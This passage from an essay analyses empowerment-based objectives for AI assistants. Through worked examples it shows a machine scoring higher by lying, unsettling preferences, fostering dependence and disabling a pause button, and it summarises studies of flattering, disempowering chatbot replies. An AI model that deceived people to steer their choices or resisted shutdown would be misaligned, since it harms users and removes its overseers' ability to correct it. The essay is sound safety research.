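| Changing what the person or the machine observes | Empowerment measured at the person's sensors, and any measure computed from the machine's own observations | Myers and colleagues for the machine's observations, the definitions for the person's |
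| Exploiting mistakes in the human model | Goal-attainment power | Heitzig and Potham |
| Keeping someone dependent on its help | All of them | Heitzig and Potham |

### Moving someone to where the options are

Suppose a woman at a junction has to enter either a hall, from which she could go on to eight places, or a workshop, from which she could go on to two. Her empowerment is 1 bit at the junction, 3 bits in the hall and 1 bit in the workshop. She prefers the workshop and chooses it nine times in ten. The machine's reward is her empowerment at the junction plus her empowerment in the room she enters.

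| What the machine does | At the junction | In the next room, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Locks the workshop | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Says falsely that the workshop is flooded, and she believes it | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The machine scores higher by lying than by locking the workshop door, because the door stays open and the person keeps her full bit of empowerment at the junction. Her actual choice doesn't affect the junction's score, but it determines which room the machine is scored on next, so the machine has an incentive to influence that choice. The assistant that closed the tunnel was responding to the same incentive, but it used physical means.

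Every measure of a person's options has this problem if the machine's reward accumulates over time, as it does in the methods of Du and colleagues, Myers and colleagues, and Heitzig and Potham. An assistant that truthfully tells the woman about a feature of the hall she didn't know about also earns 4 if she goes there. But because the reward depends only on where she ends up, the assistant will choose whichever message is more likely to get her to the hall.

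A designer could remove this incentive by comparing the person's options in each place with the options she would have there without the machine. The hall has eight exits either way, so the machine would get no reward for moving her there, while locking a door would still lower its reward and opening one would still raise it. But the machine would also get no reward for good advice about where to go.

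### Unsettling a firm preference

Effective empowerment depends again on a person's actual choices, and it can never exceed the uncertainty about her next action. The woman who takes door C nine times in ten and door B otherwise has 0.47 bits. If the machine could make her equally likely to take either door, she would have 1 bit. The machine's score would more than double because she had become less sure of what she wants, even though both doors were open throughout. If she values C at 1 and B at 0, her average enjoyment would fall from 0.9 to 0.5.

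The machine can do this without altering her character, because her policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a state can include what the machine has just told her. She might take C nine times in ten on an ordinary morning, but be evenly divided after hearing an invented complaint about C. The machine can then raise its score by telling her the complaint. Entropic choice and immediate choice have the same weakness, since they measure variety directly. Empowerment in the original sense doesn't, because it stays at 1.58 bits throughout. Goal-attainment power doesn't either, unless the confusion also makes her worse at reaching her goals.

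Myers and colleagues' theorem linking effective empowerment to reward doesn't rule this out. In the theorem, a person's behaviour follows a reward that the assistant cannot alter, and her behaviour varies because she might want many different things. In the example, she wants one thing, and her behaviour varies because the assistant has made her unsure. The theorem's conclusion could therefore fail exactly when the assistant can influence her.

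The incentive isn't always harmful. A woman who uses C out of habit might welcome an honest reminder that B exists, and the machine would gain the same half a bit for giving it. The number of options limits the gain, so with two doors it can't exceed 1 bit per move.

The coding assistant built by Ellis and colleagues had no way to raise its training score by influencing a programmer, because it learned to copy predictable continuations from finished programs, which nothing it wrote could change. This protection would weaken if engineers repeatedly retrained the assistant on programs that people had written with its help. Programmers who accept its suggestions write more of what it predicted, so their work would be more predictable to the next version, which would write more of it for them. Training would neither reward the assistant for causing this nor discourage it.

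### Scoring what people observe

Klyubin and colleagues' original measure captures how much an agent's actions can affect what its own sensors detect. If the measure is applied to a person, a machine can raise her score by giving her more to perceive. Doors C and D lead to the same room, so with all the doors open she can reach three places and has 1.58 bits. Suppose the machine puts a screen in that room that shows a garden to people who enter by C and a beach to people who enter by D. She can now perceive four outcomes, and the measure rises to 2 bits. The pictures are harmless if she knows about them, but if she thinks they are windows, the machine has added the extra 0.42 bits by deceiving her about how many places she can go.

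Ending the channel at the state of the world, as Du and colleagues do, avoids this. But the machine must then observe that state, so Myers and colleagues' warning about an assistant that restricts its own observations applies. Less information about the future can only lower the machine's estimate of someone's influence on it, but ignoring the present can raise that estimate.

Suppose a woman always crosses the road when the light is green and waits when it is red, and the two are equally common. An assistant that can see the light knows what she will do, so her action gives no extra information about where she will be next, and her effective empowerment is zero. If the assistant turns its camera away from the light, her crossing looks like a free choice with two equally likely outcomes, and its estimate rises to 1 bit. The assistant has not misled her, but it now counts her obeying a signal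 as being in control. A designer can prevent this by keeping what the assistant observes fixed, which is much easier for software than for a robot that decides where to point its camera.

### Mistakes in the human model

Heitzig and Potham's worry about "wishful thinking" applies to any human model that overestimates people's abilities. Maximising people's power to attain goals makes the problem worse, because it favours the options where the model overestimates that power the most.

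Suppose a robot can offer three rooms through ordinary doors or through a touch screen. With the doors, she gets to the room she wants 80% of the time, and the model has this right. With the screen, the model predicts 95%, but she finds the menu confusing and the true figure is 60%. With the exponent $\zeta = 2$, the scores are

$$\log_2(3 \times 0.8^2) = 0.94, \qquad \log_2(3 \times 0.95^2) = 1.44, \qquad \log_2(3 \times 0.6^2) = 0.11$$

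The robot compares 0.94 with 1.44 and installs the screen, which leaves her with 0.11. The robot has made a mistake but hasn't manipulated anyone. An incentive to manipulate could easily arise, though, if the robot estimates her competence from her record. It could then raise its estimate without improving her ability, by offering her only easy tasks or quietly finishing what she gets wrong.

The incentive is clearer in the earlier version of the objective. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, let the person's rationality vary from state to state, which gives the machine a reason to choose states where she is more rational. They see this as a way to encourage the machine to improve human thinking, which it might do by giving her clear instructions or more time to decide. But it would have just as much reason to choose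 a state where its model overestimates her rationality.

Heitzig and Potham have two partial remedies. One is that their robot usually chooses the action with the highest score but sometimes chooses others. The probability of each action is proportional to $2^{\beta_r Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's score in bits and $\beta_r$ sets how strongly the robot favours high scores. If the screen looks half a bit better than the doors, the robot chooses it about 85% of the time when $\beta_r$ is 5, the value they used in an experiment, and 59% of the time when $\beta_r$ is 1. The lower setting protects her more from bad choices that look good, but it also makes the robot less likely to make choices that really are good.

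The other remedy is for predictions that change the behaviour they predict, as when a robot treats someone as incompetent and she stops trying. Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could use the model to make counterfactual predictions, such as what she would do if the machine did not act on its prediction. They haven't tested either remedy against a person whose behaviour the machine can influence.

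### Help that leaves people dependent

None of the measures distinguishes an option a person has on her own from one that exists only while the machine is helping. If a robot holds B and C open, a woman has 1.58 bits, and she would have the same number if she knew how to work the locks herself.

Suppose teaching her takes one step, and during the lesson she can use only B. The lesson lowers the robot's score by 0.58 bits and brings no gain, so the robot would keep holding the doors instead. If she was about to ask for a lesson, the robot would even gain by telling her that the locks are too complicated. It has some reason to teach her only if there are other doors it could open once its hands were free.

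Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that discouraging dependence requires an addition to their objective. The designer would include a chance that the machine breaks down in the machine's model of the world. In the example, suppose a breakdown leaves a woman who hasn't been taught with every door shut and 0 bits, and each step counts for 0.9 of the one before. The machine then does better by teaching her if the chance of a breakdown exceeds about 0.4% a step. Their appendix recommends a rate higher than $1-\gamma_r$, where $\gamma_r$ is the machine's own discount factor. Here that is more than 10% a step, far higher than this case needs. They also consider having the machine assume that it might become corrupt and start reducing people's power, which would give it a reason to avoid making itself indispensable.

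Researchers disagree about whether dependence is a loss. Sharma and colleagues say that technology often changes behaviour and erodes skills, but they don't treat that in itself as a loss of empowerment. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, treats learning as part of a person's ability to shape her future and cites empowerment in support. In one test, a simulated user, usually a student, asks for guidance on a question without being told the answer. The assistant scores well if it explains what she needs to know and lets her work out the answer. Most people would probably side with Sharma and colleagues about navigation apps and with *HumanAgencyBench* about coursework. The difference is whether the person wants the skill, which empowerment measures don't take into account.

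### Would the machine be honest and accept correction?

Heitzig and Potham predict that a machine with their objective would communicate clearly, follow instructions and usually let people pause it. They derive these predictions from small models with one person, and each prediction depends on the human model in a different way.

The prediction about communication comes from the value of commitments. Suppose a robot has two unlabelled buttons, one for tea and one for coffee. Someone who doesn't know which is which gets what she wants half the time, and her goal-attainment power is $\log_2(2 \times 0.5^2) = -1$ bit. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to the labels, she always gets what she wants and has 1 bit. A false label would lower the score, because she would press the wrong button. Goal-attainment power therefore removes the incentive to mislead people about what their own actions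 do. This is an advantage over empowerment, which is 1 bit in all of these cases.

The less the model assumes she knows, the larger the incentive. In the 2025 version, people expect the worst action that the machine has not publicly ruled out. Heitzig and Potham explain that they chose this assumption for the incentive it gives the machine to make commitments, and "not realism". If a more accurate model predicted that she would guess the right button 95% of the time, labelling would gain only 0.15 bits, and a robot that could gain more by doing something else would skip it. The 2026 version assumes that she is perfectly rational and thinks any action still open to the machine is possible. The machine's openness therefore depends partly on a deliberate inaccuracy, which a designer might remove when improving the model without realising what it was for.

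Following instructions depends on the person's error rate, $\epsilon$. The machine asks her to choose between two actions and can then ask her to confirm. If she gives a different answer at any point, it starts again. With $k$ the number of times she has to give the same answer, and $\gamma_h$ the cost of each step of waiting, her chance of getting what she wants, reduced for delay, is

$$C = \frac{\gamma_h^k (1-\epsilon)^k}{1-\gamma_h^k\big(1-(1-\epsilon)^k-\epsilon^k\big)}$$

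If $\gamma_h$ is 0.99 and she makes mistakes 10% of the time, $k = 2$ is best, so the machine asks for confirmation once and then obeys. Under the same formula, it should ask for no confirmation if her error rate is 1%, two if it is 30%, and none if it is 49%, because at that rate her second answer is almost as random as her first. Overestimating her error rate mostly just inconveniences her. Asking someone with a 1% error rate to confirm twice lowers $C$ from 0.980 to 0.969. Underestimating it is worse, since immediately obeying someone with a 10% error rate gives her 0.891, while asking once would give her 0.964.

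This is fairly good evidence that the machine would obey when orders do no lasting harm. But the proof assumes that the machine gives no weight to the future ($\gamma_r = 0$) and that the game ends when it obeys. It doesn't cover an order that would leave the person with fewer options afterwards, such as an order to open the tunnel. Heitzig and Potham also expect the machine to withhold the means of self-harm unless it predicts she will most probably not use them to hurt herself, so its obedience would depend on that prediction.

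The prediction about correction depends most heavily on the model. The machine can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. A working pause button gives the person one more binary choice, worth 1 bit, but each step the machine spends paused deprives her of its help. Write $y$ for her power with its help, $x$ for her power without it, and $p$ for the predicted chance that she pauses it. When $x$ and $y$ are large, the machine prefers an enabled pause button to a disabled one roughly when

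$$\gamma_r\, p\,(y - x) < 1$$

In Heitzig and Potham's numerical example, the human has 100 bits with the machine and 90 without it, and the machine keeps the pause button enabled if $p$ is below about one in eleven. It disables the destroy button unless it assigns destruction a very low probability, because destruction would end its help permanently.

A machine that predicts a person will pause it 15% of the time would disable the pause button, even if the true figure were 2%, and she would then have no chance to prove it wrong. If the machine's help were worth 50 bits, it would leave the button enabled only if it predicted a pause rate below about 2%, so the more a person relied on the machine, the less easily she could stop it. The machine also gains by making her less likely to press the button while leaving it enabled. With 10 bits at stake, it would gain about 0.7 bits a step by persuading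 her to pause it 1% of the time instead of 8%. Heitzig and Potham don't discuss this last incentive, but it follows from their equations.

Heitzig and Potham do predict manipulation in one case. The machine might give people false beliefs about each other when true ones would leave everybody worse off. For example, two neighbours might each be willing to clear a shared road only if the other helps, and the machine could tell each that the other has already agreed. Heitzig and Potham think it unclear whether this would be undesirable, since it happens only when it increases people's power overall. But it is still deception, and the neighbours might well object if they found out. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the machine for the gap between what people believe about each other and what its model predicts they will do. This would discourage the lie and encourage the machine to share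 its information.

### Influence in both directions

Abel and colleagues prove a result that might seem to limit manipulation. They study an agent that sends actions to its environment and receives observations in return, and they measure the influence that runs each way. For actions $A$ and observations $O$ over $n$ steps, the influence of the actions is

$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i}; O_i \mid O_{1:i-1})$$

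This form of empowerment adds up, over all steps, how much the agent's actions so far reveal about the next observation, beyond what earlier observations already revealed. The same kind of sum with actions and observations swapped measures how much the agent's observations shape its actions, which is called *plasticity*. An agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, because the environment's outputs are the agent's inputs. When Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's influence on Bob is Bob's plasticity, and both can increase as Alice gets more chips and so has more possible bets.

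Over any one stretch of time, the two quantities have a shared limit:

$$\text{empowerment} + \text{plasticity} \le m$$

The limit $m$ depends on the length of the stretch and on how many different actions and observations are possible. Abel and colleagues illustrate the tension with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. No room lets the mouse both learn the most from the light and have the most control over it. At one end, the lever does nothing and a coin toss decides the light, so the mouse can learn from the light but not control it. At the other end, the mouse controls the light completely and learns nothing from it.

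If the agent is a person and the environment is an assistant, the theorem implies that someone who has nearly as much influence as possible over the assistant has little room to be influenced by it. This doesn't show that maximising her empowerment protects her from manipulation, because the limit applies to a single stretch of time. An assistant could influence her in the morning and leave her in control all afternoon. Also, when her influence over the assistant and its influence over her are both small, both can grow. Abel stressed that the two compete only near the limit, according to *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, Hadi's write-up of a seminar on the work.

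Even near the limit, a little influence may be enough to manipulate her. If $m$ is 10 bits and she has 9 bits of empowerment, she can still have up to 1 bit of plasticity, enough to act on the answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether the workshop is flooded. Plasticity also doesn't capture some lies. Abel and colleagues point out that an agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, since its observations could not have been different. An assistant that always says the workshop is flooded would therefore have no measured influence on a woman who avoids the workshop as a result.

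Plasticity includes both influence that works through what *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls a person's "rational capabilities" and influence that bypasses them. A person who brakes at a red light or learns to cook from a good teacher is plastic without being manipulated, and a person with no plasticity could not be deceived or taught. At the seminar, the psychologist Alison Gopnik described a caregiver as someone trying to increase another person's empowerment over a long time. Children begin with high plasticity and low empowerment, so a caregiver has to influence them a great deal before they can act for themselves. Distinguishing that influence from manipulation requires some account of goals, intentions and beliefs, which Abel agreed the framework leaves out.

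### What experiments have measured

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a machine trained on any of these measures manipulates people, and most existing experiments could not have shown it. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 experiment, a simulated person on a small grid wanted to reach a square behind a locked door, and the robot was rewarded for her power to reach any open square. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. This shows that the objective can produce useful help without any information about her real goal, but the robot could only move, carry a key and open a door, so it had no way to deceive her. Myers and colleagues' kitchen experiment could not have shown manipulation either, because the cook was a fixed imitation of human play and the robot could not tell it anything.

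A test would need a person whose choices respond to what the machine says, and a machine that can say false things. In a single choice between two open doors, the definitions imply that a machine trained on effective empowerment should learn to send messages that make people choose the two doors more equally. The original measure should give a machine no reason to favour one message over another. If the doors lead to further rooms, machines trained on either measure should learn to send people towards the rooms with more exits. Sharma and colleagues' method of rating conversations could help judge the messages, but privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations, which would miss dependence that builds up over months.

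Ellis and colleagues came closest to these conditions, since their assistant showed real programmers text that could mislead them. But they did not measure whether a suggestion led anyone to write a program they would not otherwise have chosen.

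## Can people be manipulated while all their options stay open?

A suggestion in a code editor can change what a programmer writes without removing anything she could have written. Much of the influence between people works the same way. Measures of options mostly record which outcomes a person can reach, and leave out what she believes about them and how much she values them.

### Nudges

The clearest case is the nudge, a concept from economist Richard Thaler and legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A nudge is a way of setting up a choice that predictably changes what people do without removing any option or significantly changing its cost. Sunstein counts reminders, warnings, GPS directions and default settings as nudges, but not taxes, subsidies or fines. *The Ethics of Nudging* (Schmidt and Engelen, 2020) likewise says that nudge policies change how people see the options rather than the options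 themselves.

Suppose a surgeon can tell a patient either that an operation has a 90% survival rate or that it has a 10% fatality rate. The two statements are equivalent, but some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation when they hear the first. The patient can accept or refuse in both cases, so if the state records only whether she has the operation, her empowerment is 1 bit with either wording. Effective empowerment does depend on the wording, but it is higher for whichever version brings her choice closer to 50/50, and that version isn't necessarily the fairer one.

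Philosophers disagree about whether the surgeon manipulates the patient by choosing the wording that she thinks will lead to the best decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes a common defence of nudges, that some framing is unavoidable. The surgeon has to give at least one of the figures, and if she gives both, she has to give one first. A cafeteria manager has to put some kind of food at eye level.

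The entry answers with the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a packed subway car. He can't avoid bumping into people, but he deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. The example defeats the defence as it stands, but Jones was harming his rival, while the surgeon may be trying to help her patient. Whether helpful framing is still manipulation is a separate question.

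Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that a nudged person can be reasoning well. For example, a patient who treats a 90% survival rate as a reason to have the operation isn't making a mistake. Parmer worries that a designer can then rely on people to guide themselves towards the designer's ends. Engelen (2020) holds that a realistic account of personal autonomy relieves most worries about nudges. *On the Ethics of Public Nudging* (2015) also finds little threat to autonomy, but identifies a risk to agency, meaning people's ability to shape who they become over time. According to the encyclopedia entry, philosophers have not agreed on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

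The point about options doesn't depend on settling this, because other cases are less disputable. In the entry's example, Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving, having failed to persuade her with reasons, wants her to do another. The entry lists ten tactics he might try, such as making her feel guilty, exaggerating the disadvantages of her plan, nagging her, or making her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Nine of them work entirely through what Tonya believes or feels, and her original plan remains as available as before. The exception is a threat to sulk or end the friendship if she goes ahead, which removes an outcome because she can no longer carry out her plan and keep her friend.

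Measures of options are better at detecting "sludge", Sunstein's word for making an action harder than it needs to be to discourage it. Suppose a company makes customers go through five steps to cancel a subscription when one would do. If each step multiplies goal-attainment by 0.9, a customer's capability to cancel falls from 0.9 to 0.59. Empowerment with a horizon of fewer than five steps would no longer count cancelling at all.

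### Options people don't know about, or have learned to dislike

Suppose a tenant who is behind with her rent can pay in instalments, move out, or apply for a hardship grant. Her landlord's chatbot never mentions the grant, and she has never heard of it. The chatbot hasn't blocked the grant or told her anything false. Her empowerment is still 1.58 bits, because it counts everything she is able to do. An estimate based on random simulated runs would also include the grant, since a random run may include the application she would never think of making.

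Effective empowerment does reflect that the tenant never applies for the grant. If she is equally likely to pay in instalments and to move out, her effective empowerment is 1 bit. But it would also be 1 bit for a tenant who knows about the grant and has decided to leave it for people in greater need.

Now suppose the chatbot does mention the grant, but adds that only freeloaders apply and that her neighbours are bound to find out. She knows how to get the grant and would get it if she applied, but she no longer wants to apply. Any measure of what she could do still gives her 1.58 bits. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on the safety of future AI, describes the same problem using the example of a shutdown button. Talking a person out of wanting to press the button leaves her options unchanged, whereas disabling it would reduce them.

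### What people lose in conversations with an assistant

Sharma and colleagues looked for this second kind of loss in real use. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. None of these depends on how many options she has. A prisoner who understands his circumstances and acts on his own values is empowered in this sense, although he has very little freedom.

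Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead her to believe that the forest is only degraded scrubland, which distorts her beliefs. It might push her to conclude that economic needs come first, although she cares more about the forest, which distorts her value judgements. Or she might be short of time, ask it to draft a public comment, and send the draft although it doesn't express her position. In all three cases she could have sent a different comment.

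The researchers sampled 1,499,397 conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of these from "none" to "severe" for its *potential* to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions, because a transcript seldom reveals someone's real values. The larger model also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as a user regretting a message she had sent. Software grouped and summarised the conversations so the researchers could study patterns without reading individual users' chats.

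The rates in the table are approximate. The first three columns come from Anthropic's own summary of the study, and the last is converted from percentages in the paper.

| What the conversation might distort | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
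| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion (about 9.5% in Anthropic's chart), compared with under 1% of those about software. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Distortion was more common when users were vulnerable.

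Distorted beliefs came mostly from flattery. The assistant confirmed and elaborated what the user already suspected, and seldom invented things outright. Distorted actions most often followed a complete script from the assistant, such as a message to a partner that the user sent word for word. Some users later returned and said the message hadn't sounded like them, or that they should have trusted their intuition.

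Users generally gave these conversations higher ratings, but ratings fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted against her values and regretted it. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations above average. People who don't realize they were misled have no reason to complain, so user ratings are least useful for detecting successful deception.

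Anthropic says that these users were not "passively manipulated", because they asked for verdicts and scripts and accepted them with little resistance. But Anthropic is describing its own product, and a person can ask for flattery and still become worse at judging things because of it. This is close to Parmer's worry that people can guide themselves to a place that serves somebody else. Still, the study doesn't show that Claude was pursuing an end of its own, and many of the cases look more like poor advising than manipulation. Either way, counting the users' options would have missed these cases.

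Sharma and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training would discourage disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to pick the best. These models are trained to predict which replies people prefer, and developers use their scores as a reward in training. Selecting replies this way did not substantially change the share that were disempowering.

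The study has several weaknesses as a measurement of harm. To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because on a four-level scale a rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The first filter also removed about 12% of the conversations that the full system would have rated moderate or severe.

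The researchers could detect actual distortion only when a user revealed it in the same conversation, so they treat the measured rates as a lower bound. The study also had no comparison group, so they can't tell how much the assistant contributed. Someone who believes that her colleagues are spying on her might have found agreement on a web forum instead. In more than 500,000 conversations on which users had left feedback, the rated potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This could reflect changes in the models, in the people using them, or in who leaves feedback.

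### Doing exactly what people intend

Most of these users got what they asked for. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that this is a general problem with intent alignment, which means building AI systems that act as people intend. Intent alignment takes a person's intentions as given, but an assistant can influence them. The paper argues that changing someone's preferences eventually becomes the simplest way to satisfy them, even for a system that isn't seeking power.

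They also argue that evolution has given people no reliable defence against manipulation. A person's feeling of being in control is a rough guide to whether her action caused an outcome, but not to what caused her to choose that action, so the feeling can persist after an assistant has begun to shape her choices. Meanwhile, as the assistant helps her choose, she stops considering some options, until she chooses the same one nearly every time.

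An invented example shows how this can happen without any deception. A woman can spend Friday evening at the cinema, at a concert or at a friend's house, and would enjoy each equally, at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. An assistant begins with an estimate of 0.5 for each and recommends the highest, choosing at random when they tie. It picks the cinema. After each evening it corrects its estimate by a tenth of the error:

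$$V \leftarrow V + 0.1\,(r - V)$$

Here $V$ is the estimate for that activity and $r$ is how much she enjoyed it. The cinema's estimate rises to 0.51 and the others stay at 0.5, so the assistant recommends the cinema again. If she always takes its advice, she never goes anywhere else, even though every recommendation was honest and all three options stayed open.

Her empowerment is 1.58 bits every Friday. Her effective empowerment would fall, from 1.58 bits to zero if she used to choose evenly, but it would also fall if she had simply discovered that she loved films. A designer could prevent this particular outcome by having the assistant try the other activities now and then.

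Mitelut and colleagues simulated interactions with truthful, non-coercive assistants that use this kind of learning, and found that chance biases could grow in undesirable ways. When the assistant could also affect a person's values, it could change them drastically even if its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. A weak influence can outweigh stronger ones by always pushing in the same direction. Suppose everything else in someone's life moves an opinion by one unit a day in a random direction, and an assistant moves it by a tenth of a unit a day in one direction. After 2,500 days, or about seven years, the random pushes will typically have moved it by about 50 units and the assistant by 250.

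The argument doesn't show that intent-aligned systems *must* end up this way. It applies only to systems that gain by changing people's preferences and have the means to do it. A simulation can only show the effects of the influence its designers built into it. A system scored on the preferences someone had before it started advising her would gain less by changing them, but it would also be slow to adjust when she changed her mind for good reasons.

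Mitelut and colleagues insist that agency must be a separate goal with its own penalty for loss. They anticipate the objection that people intend to keep their agency, so a system that really followed their intentions would protect it. The conversations studied by Sharma and colleagues give some support to the case for a separate goal, since users who ask an assistant what to think seem to intend, at that moment, to hand over the decision.

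If people can't tell when they are losing agency, they are poor judges of whether an interaction preserves it, so Mitelut and colleagues conclude that AI systems should increasingly make that judgement. The awkward consequence is that an assistant would sometimes refuse people what they want in order to protect their freedom. Mitelut and colleagues even think AI systems that choose people's goals for them might be safer.

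### Putting knowledge into the measure

A less drastic response is to include what people know in the measure of their options. Goal-attainment power does this, because it depends on how a person would actually pursue each goal. Suppose the tenant's possible goals are to pay in instalments, to move out and to get the grant. If she would succeed at the first two but doesn't know about the grant, her power is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. Telling her about it raises her power to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, so a chatbot with this objective has a reason to do so.

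Measuring her empowerment doesn't help when she has learned to dislike the grant, because she would still get it if she pursued it. Her empowerment is 1.58 bits both before and after the remark about freeloaders.

It also matters how a designer includes a person's beliefs in the objective. *Questions about Value Lock-in, Paternalism, and Empowerment*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, treats empowerment as subjective, so that people are empowered only if they believe they are. If someone is in a room with a closed door and a lever, telling her that the lever opens the door raises her subjective empowerment whether or not it is true. The essay suggests that the need for trust would limit such lies, because a helper can no longer raise its score once people stop believing it. This limit works for a lever she can pull, but much less well for claims she can't check. Goal-attainment power avoids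 the problem for the same reason that it discourages a false label on the tea or coffee button.

Another approach is to penalise the machine for changing what people want. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* reviews several versions. Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, proposed penalising any difference between a person's values and what they would have been had the AI done nothing. He acknowledged that this would discourage even harmless conversation about the history of philosophy. It might also discourage the chatbot from mentioning the grant, since hearing about it could make the tenant want it.

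Another version would compare what she wants with what she would conclude after unlimited time to reflect. According to the essay, this is worth considering, but there seems to be no way to train a machine to aim for it. A third version would have the AI give her information without caring what she ends up wanting. The essay objects that a good explanation requires the explainer to care whether the listener understands, and that what people believe affects what they want.

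The essay concludes that there may be no precise line between counsel and manipulation. It argues that people ordinarily think they have been manipulated when a choice traces back to someone else's free will instead of their own, and that this relies on the mistaken idea that free choices have no earlier causes. The better an AI can predict a person, the less sense that idea makes. The conclusion seems too pessimistic about easy cases. Predicting that a friend will order the fish is different from choosing her dinner, and people can object to the remark about freeloaders without a theory of free will. The difficulty is more serious for a very capable machine searching for the most effective influence that its rules allow, because it would look for the cases that the rules leave unclear.

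### Who decides which options matter?

A measure that includes what people know depends more on the list of goals, and somebody has to write that list. Suppose the surgeon's patient might want to be alive in five years, or to be at home with her family next month. With the operation, she has a 90% chance of being alive in five years but will spend next month in hospital. Without it, she has a 60% chance and will be at home.

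Suppose also that the survival wording is so persuasive that she always accepts if she wants to live longer, and accepts half the time even if she mainly wants to be at home. With the fatality wording, she accepts 70% of the time if she wants to live longer and always refuses if she wants to be at home. Goal-attainment power with $\zeta = 2$ then gives these scores:

| Goals on the list | Survival wording | Fatality wording |
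|---|---|---|
| Alive in five years | −0.30 bits | −0.61 bits |
| Alive in five years, and at home next month | 0.08 bits | 0.73 bits |

With the short list of goals, a machine choosing the wording would nudge her towards the operation, and with the longer list it would use the other wording. It never tries to guess which goal is hers, but whoever wrote the list has decided which way it will steer her.

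Measures of options are open to the objection that they are paternalistic. The essay on value lock-in was meant to avoid deciding what is good for people, because an AI might fix one set of values in place for a very long time. But it acknowledges that nobody can preserve meaningful choices without saying which choices are meaningful. For example, if a helper cuts an apple into eighths, people have more things to pick up, but nobody can have a whole apple any more. The essay also raises the question of whether people should be free to take on crippling debt, which would reduce their freedom later.

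The objection is stronger against some uses of a list than others. A machine that tells the tenant about every form of help she might want assumes much less about her than one that decides which she should take. But even a designer who tries to be neutral has to make judgements.

Sharma and colleagues hold that values are personal and that people must discover their own, so they don't want assistants to promote predetermined ones. But their ratings count tarot readings as a way of distorting someone's beliefs, a judgment some users would reject. They also say that when a user is in an acute crisis, keeping her safe should take priority over empowering her.

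## Does leaving other drivers room to manoeuvre stop a car from steering them?

On a road, a designer has fewer of these judgements to make. Another driver's options over the next few seconds are mostly the positions and speeds her car can reach, and the set she can reach safely is her room to manoeuvre. If nothing is random, her empowerment over that time is the logarithm of the number of combinations of position and speed in the set. The planner built by Sadigh and colleagues cuts in front of another driver and counts on her to brake. A car penalised for shrinking the set would have a reason not to do this.

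### The merge in numbers

The woman in the left lane is driving at 30 metres per second. Suppose she is willing to speed up or slow down by at most 2 m/s², and the car looks three seconds ahead. An acceleration $a$ that lasts $t$ seconds moves her $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$ metres from where she would have been at a steady speed:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2\times 3^2 = 9$$

She can therefore finish anywhere from 9 metres behind that point to 9 metres ahead of it, a range of 18 metres. Dividing this range into one-metre cells gives 18 places, or $\log_2 18 = 4.17$ bits. At a constant acceleration, each final position has only one final speed, so counting positions is enough.

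Now an automated car merges 12 metres in front of her at her own speed. If she keeps a gap of at least 8 metres, she can get no further than 4 metres ahead of her steady-speed point. That leaves her a range of 13 metres, or 3.70 bits. (Eight metres is far closer than a careful driver would follow at this speed, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) If the automated car brakes at 2 m/s² as soon as it is in her lane, it loses 9 metres over the three seconds. She then has to finish at least 5 metres behind her steady-speed point, which leaves her 4 metres, or 2 bits.

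A car that cuts in 15 metres ahead of her at 25 metres per second leaves her even less room. After three seconds it is level with the point she would reach if she held her speed. She has to be at least 8 metres behind that point, and gentle braking can put her at most 9 metres behind it, so she has 1 metre of room, or 0 bits.

Suppose the car gets 10 points for merging at once, 6 for waiting until there is a gap that leaves her all her room, and a fixed number of points, the weight, for each bit of room she has. Cutting in gains 4 points over waiting but takes away 4.17 bits of her room, so the car waits rather than cutting in if the weight is above about 0.96 points per bit. Merging at her speed takes away only 0.47 bits, so the car still does it at any weight below about 8.5. Between those two weights, the car stops relying on her to brake but still merges much as an ordinary driver would.

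This depends on which actions the designer counts as available to her. If emergency braking at 8 m/s² counts, she can finish up to 36 metres back, and she starts with 45 metres of room. The car that cuts in then leaves her 28 metres and reduces her empowerment by only 0.68 bits, because the measure treats slamming on the brakes like any other option.

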